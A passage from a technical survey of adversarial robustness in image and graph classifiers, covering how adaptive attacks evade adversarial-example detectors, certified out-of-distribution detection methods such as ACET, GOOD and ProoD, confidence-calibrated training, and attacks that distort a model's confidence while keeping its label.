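| Second network reading hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Detects 81%, with 28% false alarms | Evaded completely, with changes 34% larger |
| Disagreement between randomised copies, CIFAR-10 | Detects 95% | 98% of attacks succeed, with changes about five times larger |

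The detector in the last row randomly switches off units and checks whether the predictions still agree. It was the strongest of the ten, although the larger changes needed to evade it on CIFAR-10 images were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with 60% of the adversarial examples still detected. The attack worked after they rewrote it to fool many randomised copies of the network at once. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because its objective was badly chosen, rather than because the detector is strong.

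Two other results bear on the off-manifold hypothesis. One detector estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surrounded an input in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image lay in a denser region than the original photograph 80% of the time, even though the attack had not targeted the detector. An image can have unusual pixels and still have features typical of the wrong class. In the second result, a general test for differences between distributions, applied to whole sets of images, failed to distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from unaltered ones.

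One detector could identify adversarial examples on MNIST because they placed unusual weight on patterns that hardly vary in real digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits but slightly positive after an attack. The detector found no difference on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could easily avoid it on MNIST by leaving those patterns unchanged.

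### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

These results left open whether a better detector might succeed where the ten had failed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason for doubt. His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

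1. Run the detector on the possibly altered image x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, choose a label at random.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂ and the new classifier gets it wrong. If the first step caused the error, the detector mislabelled x̂, so it was not robust. If the second step did, the detector mislabelled some image within ε/2 of x̂. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector again failed within distance ε. If the third step did, the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, including x itself, which it should have labelled correctly. Every failure of the classifier therefore implies a failure of the detector, so the classifier's robust accuracy at distance ε/2 is at least as high as the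 detector's at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

When the detector is a neural network, the search in the second step is an intractable optimisation problem, so the classifier cannot be run in practice. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does, because adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. An implausibly robust classifier should therefore raise suspicion even if it is slow. The argument does not prove that good detectors cannot exist, since unlimited computation might help.

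He applied it to 14 published detectors, and the reported results of 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. Those for the Mahalanobis detector imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20/255. That in turn implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best real one had 59%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget could replace most digits with a different digit. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

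The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. It rejects an input if any image within ε/2 gets a different label. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255 and 14.2% at 16/255. If PGD found every possible error, the construction would give a detector with 61.6% robust accuracy at 16/255, but accuracy on unaltered images would fall from 87.8% to 61.6%. Published guarantees for classifiers and detectors match this factor of two in ε to within about two percentage points.

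### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Capelli and colleagues proposed a score based on the activity an input produces in many layers of the network. In each layer, they compress the activity, assign it to clusters, and use the labels of the training images in those clusters to estimate the class. They combine the estimates from all the layers into a map and compare it with the typical map for the predicted class. If the network labels an attacked photograph of a wolf "tractor", the estimates from earlier layers may still favor "wolf", and the mismatch with the typical "tractor" map lowers the score.

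They tested it on CIFAR-100 with four standard attacks that targeted only the classifier and were made without knowledge of the detector. Against PGD at 8/255, the new score had an AUROC of 79% on a convolutional network and 87% on a vision transformer, compared with 50% and 55% for the confidence baseline. Against two attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong label gets little confidence, the baseline reached 93% to 96%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified images, the new score still let through 73% of the PGD images on the convolutional network and 53% on the transformer.

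Capelli and colleagues' experiments do not support their broad claim that methods based on internal activity are more robust to attacks by design, because an attacker can also optimise that activity. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a detector that read hidden layers, and Borji's attack on heavily altered images evaded a Mahalanobis detector once the attack also minimised the feature distance.

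The October 2026 study by Kalita and Singh included an attacker who knew the detector. Their method applies six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Its score is the average of the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the mean change in confidence. An image that keeps its label under five of the six changes, with a mean confidence change of 10 percentage points, scores 0.87. The method resembles feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after simple image filters. Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing with a stronger attack, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

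Against PGD attacks not designed to evade the detector, the consistency score had an AUROC of 82.9% at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 72.6% at 8/255. A variant that measured how far the network's last-layer features moved did better, at 91.4% and 88.8%. But on images of house numbers, the variant reached only 76.8%, compared with 89.0% for plain confidence. A detector can therefore be good at detecting attacks but mediocre at detecting images from another dataset, or the reverse.

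The adaptive attack maximised

loss for the correct label − λ · instability under the six changes

on four of the networks. At 8/255 with λ = 0, it changed every prediction, and the detector's AUROC was 76%. With λ = 1, it still changed 86% of the predictions, and the AUROC fell to 67%. With λ = 5, the AUROC collapsed to 5%, but only 9% of predictions changed. That last AUROC is less alarming than it looks, since it presumably comes mostly from attacked images that failed to fool the classifier. Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker could rarely fool the network and stay stable at once. They tried only this one objective, with 20 steps, and claim no robustness. Given how Carlini and Wagner's second attempt succeeded after the first had failed, the trade-off may say more about the attack than about the detector.

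### Attacks that start from off-distribution images

An attacker can also start with an image that the detector would correctly reject, such as a house number, and alter it until the detector accepts it. This is simpler than making an adversarial example, because there is no correct label to change. For a detector whose score s is higher on familiar inputs, the attack is

maximise s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

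Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in this score too. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values. If the score is close to linear and changes by an average of 0.05 per unit change in each value, shifting every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds about 4.8. A house number with an energy score of 5 would then pass a threshold of 9.

ODIN slightly changes each input and relies on the change raising the network's confidence more for in-distribution images than for off-distribution ones. An attacker can alter an off-distribution image much more to raise that confidence before ODIN receives it, as Meinke and Hein did successfully with noise images.

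Tramèr's reduction covers only failures on altered versions of familiar images, so it does not apply to these attacks. A detector that rejected every image near a noise image would therefore not imply a breakthrough in robust classification. The guarantee for Meinke and Hein's density-based model shows that such rejection is possible, at least around noise images.

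## Training a classifier to be unsure in the worst case

Adversarial training requires a network to give the same label to every image in a small ball around each training image. A similar method for unfamiliar images requires the network to give all classes nearly equal probability everywhere in a ball around each one. Both methods search the ball for the worst point and train on it. The second method should reduce accuracy less, because a ball around an image of static contains no real photographs, so the network can give nearly equal probabilities throughout the ball and still classify photographs confidently.

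### Worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that add noise images to the ordinary training set. The simpler one, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

(1/N) Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ · E[ max_k log p_k(z) ]

The first term is the usual loss on the N real images x_i with labels y_i. The second is the average log confidence on noise images z, with weight λ. With ten classes, a noise image contributes 0 at 100% confidence, −0.7 at 50% and −2.3 at 10%, which is the minimum, so training pushes the output on noise images towards the uniform distribution.

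Adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET) replaces the second term with its worst value near each noise image:

λ · E[ max over ‖u − z‖ ≤ ε of max_k log p_k(u) ]

With the settings that Hein and colleagues used, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of real images and an equal number of noise images. Half of the noise consists of training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half is uniform noise. Blur all of it and stretch the contrast back to the full range.
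2. For each noise image, use PGD to raise the network's highest class probability. Take 40 steps of 0.0075 each, with a max-norm budget of 0.3.
3. Add the ordinary loss on the real images to the log confidence on the altered noise.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum.

Suppose the network classifies a noise image as a "frog" with 30% confidence, and PGD alters the image to raise this to 99%. CEDA trains on the original image, which adds −1.2 to the loss and is already halfway to the minimum. ACET trains on the altered image, which adds −0.01, leaving much more to correct.

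The table gives the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
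| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

CEDA brought confidence on noise down to the minimum, but an attack on the same kind of noise raised it to 98.5%. Only ACET kept confidence low on the attacked noise, and its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the plain network. ACET also reduced the share of images with over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on noise that had been scaled up and clipped to valid pixel values, though for a network trained on house numbers the share only fell to 50.2%.

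Neither method made much difference on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs. Confidence on house numbers fell sharply, but CEDA achieved most of that drop without any worst-case search. Training on noise therefore seems to teach a network to be unsure about images that differ from its training set in overall structure, and photographs of other objects do not differ enough. Results for the network trained on house numbers fit this explanation, since ACET lowered that network's confidence from 72.2% to 14.8% on classroom photographs and from 73.2% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

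The drop to 63.3% on adversarial examples is surprising, since ACET never trains on altered photographs, but these examples were still hard to tell from ordinary photographs. The AUROC for separating the two was only 51.2%, about what guessing would give. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, 59.0% of the adversarial examples also passed.

### Foreign photographs in place of noise

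If noise is too unlike photographs, the obvious remedy is to train on foreign photographs. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed at about the same time as CEDA, does this with a large and varied collection. For each foreign image z, it adds the loss

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z)

which is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning on shortened questions applies the same idea to text.

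In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compared this loss with CEDA's on the same foreign photographs and found that the difference was typically minor. They drew 50 million photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The choice of images matters more than the choice of loss. With Outlier Exposure, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rose from 84.3% to 92.4%, an improvement that training on noise had not produced.

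However, Outlier Exposure leaves the network as easy to attack as before. In one example, a plain CIFAR-10 network labelled a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee "dog" with 100% confidence. Outlier Exposure lowered the confidence to 15%, but an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, raised it back to 100%. With attacks of this size on 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the AUROC was 11.0%, compared with 92.4% without an attack.

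Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained ACET on foreign photographs instead of noise. Its AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 90.7% without an attack and 74.5% under attack, so worst-case training can work on similar-looking images if some are included in the training. This robustness may be fragile. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained ACET and attacked it with several variants of PGD and a random search, and its AUROC under attack was only 4.0%. The stronger attacks may not account for the whole difference, because the network and the collection of foreign photographs had also changed. They also found that ACET training sometimes produced almost no robustness.

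Such networks are difficult to test because the training makes their output flat around foreign images. The gradient can then be exactly zero, which stops PGD at its starting point even if a confident prediction lies nearby. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points in each ball, including a version of the image with reduced contrast. A failed attack is weak evidence that such a network is unsure throughout the ball, which is a good reason to want a proof.

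### Interval bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained such proofs with interval bound propagation. This method gives every pixel a range of possible values instead of a single value, and calculates a range for every unit in each layer.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, one between 0.2 and 0.4 with weight 2, and the other between 0.5 and 0.7 with weight −1. Its lowest possible value combines the smallest first input with the largest second one, 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3. Its highest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The range is therefore [−0.3, 0.3], which the ReLU turns into [0, 0.3], and this becomes an input range for the next layer. In general,

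upper = ReLU( W⁺ · previous upper + W⁻ · previous lower + b )

lower = ReLU( W⁺ · previous lower + W⁻ · previous upper + b )

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the constants.

In the last layer, the method bounds the differences between logits, since the softmax depends only on these. If U_kl is the largest possible lead of class k over class l, with U_kk = 0, the confidence in class k can be at most

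1 / Σ_l exp(−U_kl)

If no class's logit can exceed another's by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, a ten-class network's confidence there can't exceed 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.368), or 23.2%. For the chimpanzee, one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' networks had a guaranteed confidence limit of 22.7% throughout the ball.

The guarantee is always valid but may be too cautious. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The difference between them is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors build up from layer to layer and can make the bounds useless for a deep network. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used fairly shallow networks and trained them to have small bounds, with a loss for each foreign image of

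log( U² / 2 + 1 )

where U is the largest of all the bounds U_kl. Early in training, U can be enormous, and the logarithm keeps it from swamping the loss on real images. At U = 1,000 the loss is only 13.1. They called the method GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection.

Some of the foreign photographs still showed objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes. A network can satisfy the worst-case loss on a foreign picture of a dog only by becoming less confident about dogs in general. The researchers therefore also trained versions that apply this loss only to the foreign images with the lowest bounds in each batch. GOOD-80 applies it to the lowest 80%, and GOOD-100 applies it to every foreign image.

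The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 as the foreign images and a max-norm budget of 0.01. The last three columns give the AUROC without an attack, under the strongest attack found, and in the worst case that the bounds allow. Only the foreign images are attacked.

| Training | Accuracy | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
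| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

A guarantee of 0% means that the researchers could not prove any lower bound above zero, though an attack may not be able to push the AUROC that low. On CIFAR-10, GOOD-100's guarantee is only slightly better than guessing, and the network separates unaltered images much worse than a plain one does. GOOD-80 avoids that loss, but its guarantee is too weak to rule out attacked foreign images outranking real photographs more often than not. The guarantees rule out a complete reversal of the ranking, but they don't show that either network would be a useful filter under attack.

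The guarantees were much stronger for networks trained on house numbers, which look less like the foreign photographs. With a budget of 0.03, GOOD-100 had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100, and its accuracy of 96.3% was slightly above the plain network's 95.5%.

None of these guarantees reduced accuracy much. Networks certified with interval bounds to keep their labels on attacked CIFAR-10 images are far less accurate. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% for one such network at a budget of 2/255, compared with 90.1% for GOOD-80 at a slightly larger budget. This supports the idea that certifying that a network is unsure about foreign images lowers its accuracy less than certifying its labels on familiar ones.

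*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a similar guarantee for models that answer questions about images. If no attack within the budget can move the confidence on any input by more than γ, a right answer that starts more than 2γ above a wrong one will stay above it. For two answers that start 30 percentage points apart, any γ below 15 points is enough. None of the confidence measures the researchers tested met the condition for a useful guarantee. But the condition is stricter than necessary, and one measure stayed better than guessing overall even though the confidence on some inputs moved too far.

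### A separate certified detector

GOOD requires the classifier itself to be simple enough for interval bounds. Meinke and colleagues removed this restriction by using two networks. One is an ordinary classifier of any design, which gives class k a probability q_k. The other is a small network that interval bounds can handle, and it estimates the probability s that an image is familiar. The combined model gives class k

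s · q_k + (1 − s) / K

Meinke and Hein used the same combination earlier, with the two density models instead of a trained network. Since q_k can't exceed 1, the confidence can't exceed s + (1 − s)/K. If the bounds show that s stays below 20% throughout a ball, a ten-class model can have at most 28% confidence there, however badly an attack fools the classifier.

The small network is trained as if familiar and attacked foreign images were equally common, which makes s quite low on real photographs too. If s is 60% for a photograph that the classifier classifies with 99% confidence, the combined confidence is only 63%. Meinke and colleagues corrected for this by adding a constant Δ to the small network's output, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by exp(Δ). For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, a factor of about 20, which raises the combined confidence on the photograph from 63% to 96%. But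 the same shift also raises a 20% limit on s to 83%, so the guaranteed limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

Their model, ProoD, classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for a plain network. With house numbers as the foreign images and an attack budget of 0.01, its AUROC was 98.3% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 53.3% under attack. The strongest attack they found lowered it to 54.1%, so the bound was nearly exact. Outlier Exposure's AUROC fell from 97.3% without an attack to 0.0% under attack. ProoD also worked on larger images. For a network trained on nine types of animal from ImageNet, with aircraft as the foreign images, the AUROC was 99.8% without an attack and at least 67.4% with one.

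Another small change, using only negative weights in the last layer of the small network, makes the combined model unsure far from the training data. The ReLU units that feed this layer cannot output negative values, so as their outputs grow with distance, s falls towards zero and the confidence towards 1/K. The proof requires at least one unit's output to keep growing, which it did in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

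A guaranteed AUROC above 50% is still little evidence of how well a filter with a fixed threshold will work. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other method known to its developers could guarantee a meaningful limit on the share of attacked foreign images that would pass. The results also depend on the foreign training photographs. When the developers replaced 80 Million Tiny Images, which had drawn criticism for offensive labels, with another collection, every method had difficulty separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Researchers are still proposing new approaches, including the one in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

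ProoD does not protect familiar images against attack. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out this protection because it usually lowers accuracy. An attacker can still alter a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it "cat" with high confidence, if the small network classifies the altered picture as familiar.

### Confidence that fades as the perturbation grows

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) extended training for uncertainty to familiar images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a confident, correct label up to the limit of the perturbation budget. It doesn't specify how the network should behave beyond that limit, and Stutz and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often lie just outside it. They instead trained the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows and to be completely unsure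 at the limit. Users then reject inputs with low confidence.

For an image with the correct label y and a perturbation δ, the target is

λ(δ) · (all probability on y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

with

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖ / ε))^ρ

They set ρ to 10, which makes the target confidence fall steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target for the correct label is 100% on the unaltered image. When the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the target is 41%. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, close to the 10% of a uniform distribution.

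Half of each training batch is unaltered images, so that the network still learns to classify them confidently. For the other half, PGD searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence, whereas ordinary adversarial training searches for the one that most reduces confidence in the right class. The change is necessary because an attacker now has to cause an error that is confident enough to pass the rejection threshold.

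Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the correctly classified, unaltered images. The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10 among accepted images, taking the worst result from up to seven attacks with many restarts. The last row instead shows the share of attacked noise images that passed the threshold. Both kinds of adversarial training used only max-norm attacks with a budget of 0.03.

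| Test | Normal training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Max norm, 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Max norm, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean norm, 2 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Three-pixel border replaced | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Attacked noise accepted | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Confidence-calibrated training avoided the loss of accuracy on unaltered images and did much better against Euclidean attacks, which were not used in training, but slightly worse against the attack that was. A larger network adversarially trained with a method called TRADES had an error of only 43.5% on that attack. The fading confidence also did not extend reliably to larger perturbations of the same kind. The error was 92.4% on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.06, but only 11.9% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, after training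 at 0.3.

In the last row, the network rejected all the attacked noise, although it had trained only on photographs and altered photographs. ACET did the reverse, training on attacked noise but not on altered photographs, and was only partly successful on the altered photographs. The network in the last row may have succeeded because training it to lose confidence close to every photograph also kept its confidence low farther away. But the test used random noise, so it does not show whether the network would be unsure about photographs from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100.

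Many restarts were essential to the evaluation because even the best single run of an attack would have greatly exaggerated the new method's advantage. On house numbers, the best single run produced an error of 23.6% on the confidence-calibrated network, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

### How confident adversarially trained networks are

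Ordinary adversarial training also lowers confidence, though it does not explicitly train networks to be uncertain. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) studied 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. For each one, they trained a network of the same design without adversarial training or extra data. They then compared the two on ordinary images, PGD attacks and Squares, an attack that makes random changes without using gradients. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of a network's wrong answers.

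The robust networks were consistently less overconfident. Under PGD, the standard CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks' confidence could still help to identify errors. In both kinds of network, confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images and at detecting successful Squares attacks. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to gradient-based attacks.

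Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the standard networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure is too high for the usual ECE, because the average confidence of a network that is 95% accurate can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, or 0.05. The paper's definition includes versions that give extra weight to the largest gaps, which might explain the high figure. Either way, these numbers are poor evidence of how much adversarial training improves calibration, and Grabinski and colleagues write that robust networks are not always better calibrated on ordinary images.

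A network can also be too unsure: one that is right on 88% of ordinary images but only 65% confident on average is underconfident by 23 points. Adversarial training may produce such networks because many of the attacked training images remain hard to classify. The loss is at least 4.6 when a network is 99% confident in a wrong class, compared with at least 0.9 when it is 60% confident. A network that cannot avoid mistakes on attacked images can therefore reduce its loss by being less confident, and this lower confidence may carry over to unaltered images.

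Confidence also depends on the network's design. Two of the designs compared had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. Changing how a network shrinks its internal images, or changing its activation function, made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but Grabinski and colleagues had only a few such networks. Some of the robust networks had also used extra training data that their partners had not, so the pairs were not perfectly matched.

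More recent work uses robustness as a measure of confidence. *RAT* (2025) scores each prediction by its robust radius, the distance the input can move before the predicted label changes. The researchers tested this score on predictions with a high softmax probability, where confident mistakes are hardest to find. Every score they compared became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the probability rose, but the robust radius declined the least. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses robustness to help detect inputs from outside the training distribution.

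### When the label should change

All these methods assume that the correct output is the same everywhere in the ball. For adversarial training, this assumption fails if the ball around one image contains an image of another class. Stutz and colleagues analyse the simplest case, with two possible inputs, 0 and ε, of different classes. Adversarial training trains the classifier to predict each input's class throughout a ball that includes the other input, so the best it can do is give both inputs the more common label. If 30% of the data are at 0, the error is 30%, although a classifier that learned both labels would make no errors. Confidence-calibrated training learns both, because at a distance of ε it trains the classifier to be uncertain instead of to predict the original label, and the unaltered examples can then decide the prediction.

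The same problem can arise with real images when the budget is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the midpoint of any two images differs from each by at most 0.5 per pixel. A classifier that kept the same label within a max-norm distance of 0.5 of every image would therefore have to give all images the same label. The usual budget on MNIST is 0.3, not far below this limit.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that networks can make such errors in practice. They found the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples for leading adversarially trained and certified networks. These are small changes that alter what people see in the image but leave the network's label the same. In some cases, the networks were provably robust to the change, so they were guaranteed to give the wrong answer.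 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, one of the team, had already published on this problem, and Stutz and colleagues cite his work alongside their own two-point example.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, defences against ordinary adversarial examples make networks less accurate on these reversed ones. They trace the problem to features in standard datasets that still predict the original label after a change large enough to alter the true one. A network can rely on such a feature and ignore the details that distinguish one class from another. Robust accuracy does not reveal this, because it is calculated by treating the original label as correct for every image within the budget. Borji's unrecognisable images exploit a related weakness, but in those images the object disappears instead of turning into something else.

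Training a network to be unsure everywhere in a ball around a foreign image can also make it unsure about familiar images, since the ball may contain some. This is unlikely for noise, but not for handwritten letters shown to a network that classifies digits. GOOD-100 separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.0%, and its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters. With a budget of 0.3, its guaranteed AUROC for the letters was only 3.3%, and attacks reduced the measured AUROC to 53.8%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a capital "I" can look exactly like a 1, and a network that was unsure about every image near that "I" would also be unsure about real 1s.

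## Attacks on the confidence score itself

A network's robust accuracy does not measure how much an attack can change its confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image a score of 3, which means 95% confidence in the right class, and an attack within the budget can shift the score by at most 2.9 in either direction. The score stays positive, so the image counts as robustly classified, but the attacker can set the confidence in that class anywhere between 52% and 99.7%.

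If a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If an attacker raises every confidence to 99%, the accuracy is still 80% but the ECE rises to 19 percentage points. A system that sends answers below 90% confidence to a person would have sent all 100 before the attack but would send none afterwards, so the 20 errors would pass unchecked.

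### Changing confidence with the label held fixed

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, wrote such attacks as optimisation problems. Let k be the label that the network gives the unaltered input x, whether right or wrong, and let p_k be its probability. An overconfidence attack looks for a change δ that will

minimise 1 − p_k(x + δ)

and an underconfidence attack looks for one that will

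minimise p_k(x + δ) − max over j ≠ k of p_j(x + δ)

Both attacks must keep δ within the perturbation budget and k as the top class. Obadinma and colleagues built one version on PGD and another on a method that needs only the network's output probabilities. The second version repeatedly tries a random change and keeps it only if the objective falls and k is still the top class.

The damage these attacks can do depends on the network's accuracy. If an attack raises the confidence of every answer to 100%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is one minus the accuracy. If it lowers every confidence to the minimum of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K. For a ten-class network with 95% accuracy, the highest possible ECE is therefore 0.05 from overconfidence and 0.85 from underconfidence.

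An attacker who knows which answers are right can do more damage by lowering confidence in those and raising it in the wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues show that this can raise the ECE to as much as 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 80% accuracy, the maximum is 0.92, reached when the right answers have 10% confidence and the wrong ones 100%. Every error would then rank above every correct answer, so a confidence threshold would reject the right answers first. Galil and El-Yaniv had described a similar attack in 2021, which moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it.

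Obadinma and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on data that included CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. They report that the attacks severely distorted confidence without changing accuracy. One of their own defences was a form of adversarial training that uses these attacks. The other was a rescaling method that raises low confidence scores. It assumes that the classifier is usually right, so it would also raise scores that are rightly low because the answer is wrong. They found that all the defences they tried still had significant weaknesses. Temperature scaling would not help against the combined attack either, because no single temperature can raise confidence in the right answers while lowering it in the wrong ones.

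### Why lowering confidence is harder

An overconfidence attack is unlikely to change the label because it moves an input away from the decision boundary, while an underconfidence attack moves the input towards the boundary and has to stop before crossing it.

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network using its own features and its connections. For example, the nodes might be bank accounts and the connections payments. If a fraudster lowers an account's fraud score from 99% to 60%, the account is still labelled fraudulent, but an automated system may no longer act on it. In the experiments, the attacker knew the model's gradients and could only add or remove connections to the node under attack.

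Suppose a node's class probabilities are 55%, 40% and 5%, and changing one connection moves 8 percentage points from the top class to the second. The probabilities become 47%, 48% and 5%, which changes the predicted label. The attack has to keep the label the same, so it ends without a valid result. With an image, the attacker could try a smaller change, but a connection in a graph is either present or absent. When Dang and colleagues adapted the original underconfidence attack to graphs, many attempts failed without making any change, mostly on predictions with about 55% confidence.

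The original objective also aims too high. It reaches its minimum when the top two classes tie, which can happen at 50% confidence, although the lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. Dang and colleagues replaced it with

Σ_k p_k log(K · p_k)

which is zero only when all K classes are equally likely. Their attack also favours connections that are unlikely to change the label, tries to restore the label if it does change, and explores several altered graphs in parallel. In a test of 100 attempts, the number of successes rose from 76 to 100, and the average drop in confidence from 29 to 36 percentage points. Changing connections at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 24 points, so most of the effect did not require a clever search.

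The table gives the ECE of graph networks after temperature scaling. The figures without an attack come from the overconfidence experiment.

| Dataset | No attack | Overconfidence | Underconfidence, original | Underconfidence, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

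Lowering confidence is harder than raising it, but successful attacks that lowered it damaged calibration more. This would be expected from the limits above for accurate networks, whose confidence has little room to exceed their accuracy. On Citeseer, the overconfidence attack reduced the ECE, which can happen when a network starts out underconfident. One calibration method, DCGC, which adjusts the weights of the connections, was much more resistant on Cora, where its ECE was 0.028 under both versions of the underconfidence attack.

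Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. This is true of underconfidence attacks, but their formula for overconfidence attacks does not match the usual ECE. For a ten-class network that is always right, the formula gives an error of 0.90, while the ECE at 100% confidence would be zero.

### Attacks that target entropy

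Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested an attack that spreads the probabilities as widely as possible:

maximise H( p(· | x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where H is the entropy. The label may change during this attack. Their networks averaged predictions over uncertain weights, and the Euclidean budget was 2. The table shows results on MNIST. The log loss is the average of −log p for the correct class, so lower is better.

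| Training | Accuracy: no attack / entropy / PGD | Log loss: no attack / entropy / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% / 89% / 6% | 0.12 / 0.41 / 16.33 |
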